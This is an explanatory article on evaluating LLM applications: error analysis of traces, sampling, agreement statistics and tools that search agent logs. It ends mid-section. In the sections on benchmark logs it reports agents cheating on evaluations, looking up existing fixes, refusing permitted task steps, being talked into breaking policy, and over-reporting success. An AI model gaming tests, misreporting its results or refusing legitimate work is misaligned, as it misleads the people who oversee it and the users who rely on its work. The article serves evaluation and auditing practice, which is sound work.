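# Using language models in the evaluation workflow for LLM applications

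## What evaluating an LLM application involves and where models help

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text, and an LLM application is a product with such a model inside it. For example, an assistant that answers text messages for an apartment complex and books tours for prospective renters has a model, a prompt full of house rules, a search over floor plans and prices, a tool that writes to a calendar, and ordinary code that connects these parts. Any of the other parts can fail even when the model works well. Evaluating the application means finding out how it fails, how often, and whether the latest change helped. An *eval* is one repeatable test that checks one behaviour of the application on relevant examples.

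Most of the work in evaluating an LLM application is reading, note-taking, sorting and marking. Language models do all of these quickly and cheaply, so teams now hand parts of the job to them, though it is less obvious than it seems which parts are safe to hand over.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Model makers publish benchmark scores, which people also call evals. In *AI Evals*, the FAQ on Hamel's Blog, AI product consultant Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teaches a course on evaluation with him, distinguish these benchmarks from evaluations of a specific application. Benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Terminal-Bench (complex work in a command-line environment) compare general-purpose models on shared tasks. In their example, a company with an agent that cancels orders wants to know whether the agent picked the right order and waited for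 the cancellation to go through before telling the customer so. The company can learn very little about this from a score on graduate-level science questions, because the benchmark doesn't test the agent on the company's systems.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) ran models inside three applications at the software company EPAM: a database migration agent, a documentation chatbot and an agent for enterprise support. They made the same configuration change on three deployments and measured the accuracy of intent classification (working out what a user wants) each time. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and didn't change on the third. If a team's own result doesn't carry over from one deployment to the next, a result from a public leaderboard is even less likely to. The migration agent could also report more success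 than an independent check confirmed. When Grynets and colleagues checked 216 converted units against a real Oracle database, only 108 were demonstrably correct.

Some of these comparisons rest on small or single-run samples, and one result goes against the rest. In the support agent, swapping the model changed the average number of actions with a lasting effect per run far more (from 0.5 to 1.8) than swapping the software framework around it (0.4 to 0.7). So the choice of model matters, and a benchmark is a fair way to draw up a shortlist, but a team can't use it to predict what will happen after that. In finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that nobody should approve an LLM system for production on benchmark performance alone.

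A better benchmark, made for leasing assistants, may be hard to build. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which reports 74% reliance on human evaluation, gives reasons from interviews with builders. One team had proprietary tools and localised dialogue for each client, so there was nothing standard to test. Builders of insurance agents learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients. A leasing assistant is closer to these agents than to a coding agent, whose mistakes a compiler or test suite can catch at once. A bad booking may go unnoticed until nobody shows up for the appointment.

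As a result, many companies struggle to judge whether their product has improved. In a survey of 27 AI product companies, *AlphaEval* (2026) found that 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it. Collecting more scores won't necessarily help. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 practitioners and found teams that couldn't act on the evaluation data they had collected, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval step or the model. A falling score can show that something is wrong, but somebody has to look at what the application did to find out what.

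### One trace through the loop

Evaluators look at a *trace*, the full record of one run, with its messages, model calls, tool calls, retrieved documents and results. A single step in a trace, such as one tool call, is a *span*. Vendors of logging tools define both words in their own ways, which causes some confusion. A spreadsheet is enough to start with.

Husain and Shankar work through the following real, anonymised trace in *How to Master AI Evals*, a recorded demonstration. The person texting lives in California and hopes to move to Texas by mid-March.

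| Stage | What the renter read | What the tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | The assistant can arrange a virtual tour | Nothing |
| Booking | The virtual tour is all set, for 22 January | Booked an in-person tour |
| Correction | After the renter points out that today is the 22nd: the tour has moved to tomorrow | Booked a second in-person tour and left the first in place |

**Read.** Because the assistant can't reschedule, it has now booked two visits for someone who is a thousand miles away and expects a video link, but the complex offers no virtual tours. The middle column alone looks like decent service, so only a reader who sees both columns and knows what the complex offers will catch this.

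**Note.** The reader writes down what went wrong, in free text and with no fixed categories. Husain made two short notes on this trace: no rescheduling, and no virtual tours, only in-person ones. This is called *open coding*, a term from qualitative research in the social sciences. Speed matters more than polish. Husain spends about thirty seconds on a trace, and Strick van Linschoten (2025), in *Error analysis to find failure modes*, a set of notes from the course, estimates about an hour for a hundred traces. A reader short of time can record just the first failure in each trace, since early errors tend to cause later ones. At this stage readers don't ask *why* anything happened, but they do write down problems that aren't the model's fault, such as a missing feature.

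**Group.** The next step, *axial coding*, sorts the notes into named categories. Each category is a *failure mode*, and the whole set with its definitions is a *failure taxonomy*. For the demonstration, Husain gave the notes to Claude, Anthropic's model, and asked for five or six categories. Some of the categories it returned, such as "capability limitations", were too broad to act on. Shankar objected to "temporal issues" because a person told to label traces with it wouldn't know what to look for. Husain rewrote the list by hand and then had a model assign each note to a category through a spreadsheet formula, correcting as needed. OpenAI's developer guide *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) uses a similar leasing assistant as its example. The guide puts the note "failed to cancel the original appointment when rescheduling" under a category for tour scheduling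 and rescheduling, where the double booking above would also go.

The last step is to **count** the errors in each category, which a pivot table can do. Husain's hundred or so traces contained around forty errors, and the table showed which categories held most of them. A team may still decide to put a rarer error first because it is so damaging, such as failing to pass an upset tenant to a human. Reading, noting, grouping and counting together make up *error analysis*.

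**Fix.** The two problems noted in this trace probably need different fixes. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the complex offers only in-person tours might stop the assistant from offering virtual tours that don't exist. If the assistant has no tool for cancelling appointments, changing the prompt won't fix the double booking, and an engineer will need to add the tool.

**Measure.** A few lines of code can test for the double booking by asking the assistant to move a tour, then checking that the calendar holds exactly one booking for that renter. Other failures take judgement to detect. It is hard to write a rule in code for when the assistant should have passed a conversation to a human, so a team may use a *model judge*, a language model prompted to score or label another system's output. The team runs the same checks after each change and goes back to reading when new kinds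 of failure turn up.

### The NurtureBoss case

That trace comes from NurtureBoss, whose assistant handles enquiries, tours and marketing for property managers by voice, text and chat. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how the company first went through the loop. The founder's team built a simple viewer with space for notes beside each conversation, and annotated dozens of them. A language model grouped the notes into a taxonomy of failure modes. The team then mapped every conversation to these failure modes and counted how often each occurred.

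Three kinds of issue made up over 60% of all problems: conversation flow (missing context and awkward replies), handoff (failing to recognise that a human should take over), and rescheduling, where the assistant mishandled dates. It failed 66% of the time on requests like "let's schedule a tour two weeks from now". The team sorted the date failures into types and wrote tests for them, and the success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. The team had found so many other problems in the notes that the fixes took several weeks.

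These numbers don't support strong conclusions. Husain was a consultant on the project, doesn't say how many date requests the 95% is based on, and has no comparison with a team that spent the same weeks fixing whatever seemed most urgent. The 60% is a share of only the problems that the readers noticed, sorted into categories they devised, and "conversation flow" is a broad category that Husain wanted to split into three in the later demonstration. The finding about dates is still convincing, because it identified a specific, fixable problem that no general score for "helpfulness" would have led anyone to. Husain has watched teams celebrate a 10% gain on such a score while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

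### Husain and Shankar's division of labour

At NurtureBoss, people wrote the notes and a model sorted them. Husain and Shankar describe a general version of this division of work in *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?*, published on Hamel's Blog in August 2025.

Models can help with four tasks, as long as a person checks their work. Once someone has written notes on 30 to 50 traces, a model can make a first pass at grouping the notes. It can also match new notes to existing categories and suggest changes to the application's prompt when a problem keeps recurring. Finally, it can look for patterns in the labels, for example that complaints about lag triple at peak hours.

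Four other jobs stay with people, and for most of them Hamel's Blog gives an example of what would otherwise go wrong:

- *The first reading of raw traces.* Users keep mentioning "lag", a model files the complaints under general performance issues, and the team never sees that slow replies are a problem of their own.
- *Approval of the categories.* A model puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although one is a stability problem and the other a performance problem, with different fixes.
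- *Ground-truth labels*, the human labels against which a team tests a model judge. A person has to validate each one by hand, since a judge can't be better than the answers it is tested on.
- *Root causes.* Some bugs appear only in a particular workflow, such as when users paste data from Excel, and Husain and Shankar think only human review will find them.

The FAQ still gives that answer as of November 2026, but the advice around it has changed. In July 2025, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (Husain and Shankar) recommended that people review at least 100 traces, and did not include an agent in the search for failures. Since a revision in September 2026, *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar) has recommended that a person annotate at least 30. An agent then searches the rest for likely instances of the same failures, and the person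 accepts or rejects each suggestion until new reviews stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones. The pool is still about 100 traces, but nobody has to read all of them. The person reviews the first 30 without the agent because its early guesses can bias the reader, as *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) explains.

Their tools have moved in the same direction. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that updates the taxonomy while a person annotates, checks earlier records for each new pattern, and picks the next traces to read. So the rule against delegating the first reading still holds, but the required reading is now less than a third of what it was. By the end of September, Husain (2026) had tried an automated eval tool from Anthropic on leasing-assistant traces and was impressed by how many real issues it found by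 itself, but was still unwilling to adopt it.

Husain and Shankar's case for drawing the line where they do rests on their consulting and teaching, and the FAQ describes its contents as "sharp opinions" and "not universal truths". Shankar reports that when the two of them paste a trace into ChatGPT in class and ask whether the assistant was correct, the answer is usually yes, but the result was mixed when they tried this with one trace during *How to Master AI Evals*. ChatGPT flagged that the assistant had ignored a renter's request about the position of a bathroom, but missed the formatting marks that would show up as stray asterisks in a text message. It also flagged that the assistant had listed only three apartments, which Husain thought was about right for a phone.

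It also conflates two reasons for keeping a person involved. One is that the model may lack information the person has. Husain knew from working with the company that the complex had no virtual tours, and a model with that fact in its prompt might have flagged the double booking too. Better context can close such gaps, and models have also been improving. The other reason is that people partly work out what they count as a failure by reading outputs, which is called criteria drift, and a model can't apply a standard that nobody has formed yet. If missing information is the main reason, models should keep taking over more of the work, but if criteria drift is, some human reading will remain necessary however capable models become.

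Either way, someone can check these claims for each job by giving a model and an expert the same traces and seeing how closely they agree.

### How to measure agreement

Agreement turns out to be slippery. Suppose an expert has labelled 100 traces from the leasing assistant for one failure mode, say a missed handoff, and found it in 20 of them. A model judge then labels the same 100 without seeing the expert's answers. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

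| | Judge flags a failure | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: failure | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Expert: acceptable | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of traces on which the judge and the expert give the same label, here (14 + 72) / 100, or 86%. It can mislead when most traces are acceptable. A judge that passes everything would agree with the expert on all 80 acceptable traces and score 80%. Husain calls raw agreement the trap metric for this reason, and OpenAI gives the same warning, using the example of a judge that always passes, is 95% accurate and never finds a failure.

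Measuring two rates separately avoids this problem. The *true positive rate* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 14 / 20 = 0.70. The *true negative rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, here 72 / 80 = 0.90. "Positive" means that a failure is present, as a positive medical test means that a disease is present. The judge that passes everything has a true negative rate of 1 but a true positive rate of 0, which shows that it is useless. Which rate matters more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed handoff means that a tenant with a legal complaint gets no answer, a team will accept some false alarms.

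*Cohen's kappa* gives a single number, and corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its 22 flags and 78 passes at random. Both raters would call a trace a failure 0.20 × 0.22 = 0.044 of the time and acceptable 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.624 of the time, for a total of 0.668. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

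Kappa treats both raters alike, whereas the other two rates treat the expert's labels as correct. Kappa is therefore well suited to comparing two human experts, which is what Hamel's Blog recommends it for. It is less informative about a judge because it doesn't show whether the judge's errors are missed failures or false alarms.

Kappa also depends on how common the failure is. If the failure occurs in 5% of traces instead of 20%, the same judge, with the same rates of 0.70 and 0.90, catches 35 of the 50 failures in 1,000 traces and raises 95 false alarms. Nearly three in four of its flags are then wrong. Raw agreement rises to 89%, but kappa drops to about 0.34. Comparing kappas across studies therefore requires knowing how common the failure was in each sample.

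The estimate is also imprecise because the table contains only 20 failures. With that sample, a measured true positive rate of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.85, so the judge might be catching slightly fewer than half of the missed handoffs or most of them.

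## Choosing which traces people should read

A leasing assistant that serves many buildings may hold thousands of conversations a day, but one person can read perhaps a hundred of them. Which hundred they read largely determines which failures the team finds.

The simplest method is random sampling. Every trace has the same chance of selection, so the failure rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. However, random samples often miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of traces, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 30 has only about a 26% chance.

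Targeted samples improve the odds of finding a problem by starting from a sign of trouble. Hamel's Blog lists several signs, including negative user feedback, extreme values such as a very slow reply or an unusual number of tool calls, and flags from an existing classifier. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) adds runs that came close to a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut. It also advises reading extra traces of any rare but important kind. To save time, a reader can read only a few turns before and after the suspicious moment.

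Any of these signs can mislead. A conversation may be long just because the renter is chatty, and feedback doesn't cover problems that users don't notice. In the double-booking trace from NurtureBoss, the renter saw only a message that the tour had moved, so they had no reason to complain that the first booking was still in the calendar.

### Why a targeted sample gives no failure rate

Suppose the assistant handled 10,000 conversations last month, and renters complained in 300 of them. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

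| | Traces | Missed handoffs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter complained | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| No complaint | 9,700 | 194 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 314 | 3.1% |

Someone who reads 100 of the complaints will find about 40 missed handoffs, although the true rate across all traces is 3.1%. No calculation on those 100 traces can recover the true rate, because none of them comes from the other 9,700, which contain most of the missed handoffs (194 of 314). Reading only complaints also distorts the ranking of failure modes, since problems that renters notice and report will look more common than silent ones like double bookings.

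A second sample fixes this. If the reader also takes 100 random traces from the conversations without complaints and finds two missed handoffs, weighting each group by its size gives an overall rate of 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 3.1%. This estimate is rough. With only two cases in 100, the true rate among conversations without complaints could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from just under 2% to about 8%.

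### Searching the whole collection

Software can also search every trace and pass only the matches to a person. The cheapest way is to search for particular words. Dubois and colleagues read a few transcripts from agents that had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks, and found the agents refusing to perform key steps. They then searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many different ways.

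They then described four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had a model read each transcript in full. Its labels matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time. While checking the results, they noticed that some agents gave up by calling the task unsolvable, a behavior their description hadn't covered. They widened the description and compared the model's new labels with the same human labels, so the second comparison wasn't an independent test.

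Dubois and colleagues did this in Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Meridian Labs. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* calls each search a "scanner", which may be a text pattern or a model given a question to answer. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*, the tool can read traces from common logging products such as LangSmith and MLflow, so product teams can use it as well as benchmark teams.

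Docent, from the research lab Transluce, works in a similar way. The user describes a behaviour and a model checks each run for it. In one of Transluce's examples, Docent makes 100 model calls to read 100 transcripts, then one more to read all the summaries. Transluce says a newer version can also compare scores between two versions of an agent, read the failing transcripts to explain a drop, and cite the runs behind each claim. The citations let a person check the explanation without repeating the search. The prompt for the investigating agent in *Insights Generator* (2026) similarly requires a word-for-word quotation for every piece of evidence. It also forbids generalising from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison.

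All of these tools can be expensive. Dar (2026) argues in *Taxi* that cost, delays and rate limits make it impractical to have a language model read every trace at production volume. Taxi, a system from the security company Rival, converts each step of a trace into an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts), groups similar steps into clusters, and uses a language model only to name each cluster from a few examples. Engineers can then search the full text with ordinary database queries. The clusters give readers a varied set of traces to start from, but Dar warns that long text is hard to cluster well and that old clusters may not fit new behaviour.

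### What searches found in benchmark logs

Benchmark logs are a good place to try these tools because each run already has a score to compare with the search results.

Some of those scores were too low. In 2025 Transluce used Docent on InterCode, a benchmark of coding tasks, and found agents trying to use software packages that the test environment lacked. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate from 68.6% to 78%. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused 10% of the time and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30% of attempts, both of which count as ordinary failures in a pass rate.

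The closest benchmark to a leasing assistant is τ-Bench Airline, in which customer-service agents deal with simulated passengers. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) searched its logs from 13 models. Two language models were used to judge whether each run deserved a pass, given the reference answer but not the official result. After checking by hand, Kirgis and colleagues concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, with contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. They had developed the search by looking at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so it was better suited to finding scores that were too low than too high.

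They also found a weakness that didn't show in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the simulated passengers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking airline policy roughly four times as often. A property manager would want to know about such a weakness before letting an assistant discuss fees.

Other searches found scores that were too high. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Three models score each transcript against a list of known cheats, and the published figures include only detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10 (CAISI, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on the security benchmark Cybench. The figure was 4.8% on an internal benchmark, because agents crashed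 the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor hid the code's history and restricted internet access, although some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet.

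Developers, rather than the model, are sometimes responsible for the cheating. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues found that the developers of the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had given it files containing answers. When the researchers replaced the affected runs with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the top entry's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%.

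### AgentPex and rules from the agent's own prompt

A team that doesn't know what to search for can start with the instructions it gave the agent. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks traces against them.

AgentPex first puts each trace into a standard format containing the prompt, the tool descriptions, and the messages. It then asks a model to list only the checkable rules that the text states outright. The rules cover what replies may contain, the order of steps, forbidden sequences of tool calls, and the values each tool accepts. From the user's request, the model also predicts a plan and the state in which the task should end. Separate model judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each set of rules. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score on any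 check AgentPex treats as critical.

In one example, a customer with seven flight reservations asks an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and gets full marks from the benchmark. AgentPex gives it 85 because the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, remarked that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and never checked that the cancellations had gone through. The missing check is probably the most serious of the three faults. But AgentPex took that requirement from its own predicted plan, so a flag like this may only mean the plan was too cautious.

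Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 traces from τ²-bench, which covers telecoms, retail and airlines. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. Among 58 Claude traces with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. This figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because 449 of the 723 violations counted in Claude's traces were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool at the same time. More worryingly, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times and the other two models never did, even though all three had similar benchmark scores.

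AgentPex is a weaker guide to whether the task succeeded. Sharma and colleagues used its scores for reply rules to predict failure on the benchmark, with an AUC of 0.68. A randomly chosen failed trace would therefore score lower than a successful one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A cut-off of 65 points caught 48% of the failed traces. Human annotators agreed with all 13 flagged violations they examined, but they looked at only two cases that AgentPex had passed, too few to show how often it misses violations.

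Each trace took about nine model calls and cost around $0.019, so 5,000 conversations a day would cost about $95. Dar's objection to reading everything therefore probably applies more to agents with much longer runs than to a leasing assistant. Finding time to read the flags is harder. If most successful conversations contain some violation, nobody will get through all the flags, and Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue unless tools merge duplicates and rank violations by severity.

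### Failures nobody described

AgentPex could easily miss the virtual tour that the leasing assistant invented. If the prompt doesn't say that the complex offers only in-person tours, AgentPex has no rule to extract. Other scans have the same limit, because they return traces that fit a description somebody has already written. A search for mishandled rescheduling would find the double booking but miss a conversation whose only fault was the offer of a virtual tour.

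Vaguer descriptions help a little. Transluce suggests that users who don't know what they are looking for start with a general description, such as "types of environment issues", and refine it after seeing some results. CAISI's list of cheats includes an "other" category for the same reason. But the model still has to recognise the failure when it reads the trace. Even a search for a familiar problem can miss many examples. On Cybench, Stein and colleagues found nearly four times as many examples of cheating as previous audits had. Their method clusters related traces and has an agent investigate the suspicious groups, so it can use evidence that no single trace contains.

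People can catch some of the failures a scan misses by reading a sample of the traces it didn't flag. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged traces, and Hamel's Blog advises keeping some random traces in every batch. Even if a reader finds no failures in 100 random unflagged traces, the failure rate among all unflagged traces could still be as high as 3%, or 300 in every 10,000.

### Active learning and the Error Discovery skill

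A team can also choose traces as it reads, using each label to decide which to read next. This is active learning, a machine learning technique in which a system selects the examples that would be most useful for its next update and a person labels them. Husain and Shankar's Error Discovery skill (2026) works this way. The skill is a set of written instructions for a coding agent, used to update a taxonomy during annotation.

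In the walkthrough described on Hamel's Blog, the agent first clusters the traces and picks examples from each cluster so that the first batch is varied. The person reads them in a review app and writes notes on what went wrong. A command watches the file where the app saves these notes. When a new note is added, the agent revises the categories and picks the next traces, looking for either similar cases or different failures. The agent may not suggest failures itself until after the first 30 traces.

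Suppose a reader first notices a double booking in the twelfth trace. The agent adds a category for it and goes back through the first eleven. It may find that the fourth trace also has two bookings, which the reader missed because the assistant's reply was polite and sounded right. Without this step, the reader would judge early traces more leniently than later ones, because they didn't yet know what to look for. The agent might next pick another rescheduling conversation, to see whether the problem recurs, or one about pets or parking, which the reader hasn't seen yet.

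That last choice is difficult because an agent that keeps picking similar cases will define the first few failures very well but may never reach the others, while one that always looks for something new will leave each category with a single example. Husain says that the skill removes much of the friction from error analysis, but doesn't compare it with reading the same number of traces in random order, so it's hard to say how many extra failures it finds. The counts it produces aren't failure rates, because the agent chose traces in order to find those failures. To learn how often double bookings happen, the team still has to label a random sample.

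## Writing notes on what went wrong in a trace

After a team picks its traces, someone has to read them and write down what went wrong. Husain does this with another NurtureBoss conversation in *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast (2025). A renter asks for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant checks the listings, replies that it has several one-bedrooms but none listed with a study, and signs off politely when the renter thanks it. Husain's note reads "Should have handed off to a human". The assistant's replies may all have been accurate, but the product is meant to turn enquiries into tenants, and it was losing this renter.

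In the next trace, the renter has split a thought across several text messages and the assistant can't interpret the fragments. Husain writes that the conversation flow is "janky". Both notes are open codes, written in whatever words came to mind. A model can produce notes of the same form in seconds.

### What the model gets and what it returns

The model needs the trace, split into numbered steps, and the product facts that a good reader would know. For the leasing assistant, these might include that the complex offers only in-person tours, that the assistant has no tool for cancelling appointments, and when a human should take over. The model should write a free-text critique of every step that went wrong, with evidence, and the prompt should not include a list of error types.

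The prompt should also tell the model to treat the trace as data, because a trace is full of instructions meant for another model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study in which Claude annotated failed agent runs, took this precaution.

For the double booking described earlier, the output might look like this. (The step numbers and wording are invented for illustration.)

| Step | What the assistant did | Critique |
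|---|---|---|
| 4 | Offered a virtual tour | The complex has only in-person tours, so this offer is false |
| 7 | Booked a tour for 22 January | The renter expects a video link, but the calendar shows an in-person visit |
| 11 | Booked a tour for 23 January | The booking for the 22nd is still there, so the renter now has two |

The critique of step 11 depends on the booking in step 7, so a model given only step 11 would see an ordinary booking.

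### One step at a time or the whole trace

A person or a model can judge a trace as a whole or step by step. Judging it step by step catches faults that a good outcome hides. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system in which one agent assigns questions to others. The final answer is correct, so a reader who gives the run a single score would call it a success. But the agents wasted eight rounds of searching, and one agent, asked to confirm that a man was an actor, reasoned that he was a software engineer and then answered "yes".

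In their course, Husain and Shankar advise writing notes at the level of the whole trace, because many errors show up only in context (recorded in Bakshi, 2025, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader*).

The two positions can be reconciled, because a model can read the whole trace first and still attach each critique to a step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a separate instance of Claude read each run to the end before writing anything. It completed 96 records and rated its confidence as high on only 38 of them. Software confirmed that every record had the right format, but that is not evidence that the content was right.

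Atla, a company that sold evaluation tools, compared the methods directly in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025). Its expert annotators and model judges marked the faulty steps in about 50 failed traces (about 700 steps in total) from Tau-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. In one version of the task they also wrote a free-text critique of each faulty step, and in the other they chose an error type from a fixed list.

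Atla measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works for any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The human annotators agreed very well on where the errors were, with an alpha of 0.865. On the type of error, alpha was 0.094, which means they disagreed about 91% as much as if they had labelled at random. Yet they had mostly seen the same problems. When Atla sorted their free-text critiques by meaning, agreement rose to 0.759.

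This is decent evidence for writing the note first and choosing the category later, but it doesn't rule out fixed lists. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a human and a model picked failure names from a shared dictionary after a round of calibration, and reached kappas of 0.72 on cases from the research literature and 0.81 on those from GitHub. Atla's annotators may have had a bad list, or too little practice with it.

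Atla then built a model judge to write critiques step by step, and had human experts review its work on new traces. They accepted 88.5% of the locations it flagged but only 64.3% of its critiques. If both figures refer to the same flags, the judge found a faulty step but explained the fault wrongly or inadequately in roughly a quarter of cases. That record is tolerable if people use the judge to find where to look, but poor if its notes go straight into the next stage, because a team builds its categories from the wording of the notes.

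The acceptance rates also leave out the faulty steps that the judge never flagged. Atla did not measure these misses directly, but it tested how many failed tasks a model could catch, using Tau-Bench's own record of which tasks the agent failed. A model that read the entire trace and gave one verdict caught 55% of the failures. Adding the step-by-step critiques to its prompt raised this to 72%.

Some of that gain may not be real, because Atla had deliberately tuned the step judge to flag too much, and a model that reads a long list of complaints will probably predict failure more often, whether or not the task failed. A false-alarm rate would show whether this happened, but Atla doesn't give one. The benchmark's verdicts aren't fully reliable either, since the audit found half of its airline tasks faulty.

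Atla had a commercial interest in the result, and its post ends with an invitation to try the product. The post doesn't name the model Atla used, which must be more than a year old by now. A current model would probably do better on all of these measures, but how much better is unknown.

### GPT-5.2 as the coder, with people reviewing

Researchers who need to label thousands of failures have tried having models write the notes while people make the decisions. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models often do worse on a question when it is presented as an image instead of text. They borrowed their method from grounded theory, a social science approach in which researchers build categories from the data.

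GPT-5.2 received 1,000 wrong answers, each with the question and the correct answer. For each one, it wrote a short description of the failure, then assigned an existing code or proposed a new one. This produced 415 codes. GPT-5.2 then compared further errors with the list, and a person approved or rejected every new code, merger or change of wording it proposed. The process stopped once 50 errors in a row had added nothing new. Finally, a human expert grouped the remaining codes into seven categories. The model calls cost about $500, including those used to sort 5,245 errors into the finished categories.

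To test the categories, Sun and colleagues compared human labels with those of two models on a sample of 50 errors. Kappa was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.5. The hardest distinction was between getting a fact wrong and reasoning badly from correct facts, which is important for their conclusions. They also admit departing from classical grounded theory, in which people do the most creative part of the coding themselves.

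Their model had an easier task than a reader of leasing traces, because it was told that every answer was wrong and was given the correct one. The reader has no correct conversation for comparison, and most of the traces will contain no serious fault.

### Five models coding the same runs

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, used several models so that one could notice what another missed. They studied agents that search the web and write long reports. A model first wrote a failure analysis of each run. Five models from different companies then coded the runs, starting from the same three example concepts. The runs came in two batches:

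| Coding model | Batch A: raw codes | Batch A: after merging | Batch B: raw codes | Batch B: after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 197 | 21 | 477 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 125 | 21 | 214 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 19 | 12 | 364 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 11 | 109 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 17 | 8 | 29 | 16 |

On the same material, one model wrote 17 codes and another wrote 197. Qwen wrote 19 codes in the first batch and 364 in the second. After merging, every model had between 8 and 21. The raw counts depend more on how finely a model splits problems than on how many different problems exist, so a long list of model-written codes is not good evidence that a product is very broken.

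To merge codes, software found pairs with similar embeddings and a model decided whether to combine them. Codes that appeared too rarely were dropped, which is risky to copy because rare failures can matter. If a leasing assistant mishandles one legal complaint in 500 conversations, its owner would want to know. Sun and colleagues also removed codes that occurred only once, but kept conceptually important ones.

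Combining the five lists left 51 concepts. Three experts labelled samples of runs, spent about five hours after each round settling their disagreements, and ended with 14 categories. Zhang and colleagues then compared experts' labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't one of the coders. Agreement (alpha) averaged 0.82 for one research agent and 0.85 for another across three broad groups of failure: reasoning, retrieval and generation.

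Both research teams got good numbers, but they addressed a different question from Atla's. They measured whether people and models apply finished categories in the same way, after people had spent hours refining those categories. They did not measure whether a person reading the same runs would have written the same notes.

*Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) evaluated the notes themselves, using human experts to rate codes written by six open-source models and by human coders. The models generally got higher ratings on easy sentences, where the human coders tended to read too much into the text, but the human coders did better on difficult ones. The study used single sentences, so the result may not carry over to long traces, but it suggests that a model's notes are most trustworthy on easy cases, where a team has the least need for them.

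### The case against delegating the first reading

Husain and Shankar's rule about the first reading is based partly on what a model doesn't know about the product. In the podcast, Shankar offers to bet money that ChatGPT would find nothing wrong with the invented virtual tour. The bet is not a test result, but the worry behind it is reasonable.

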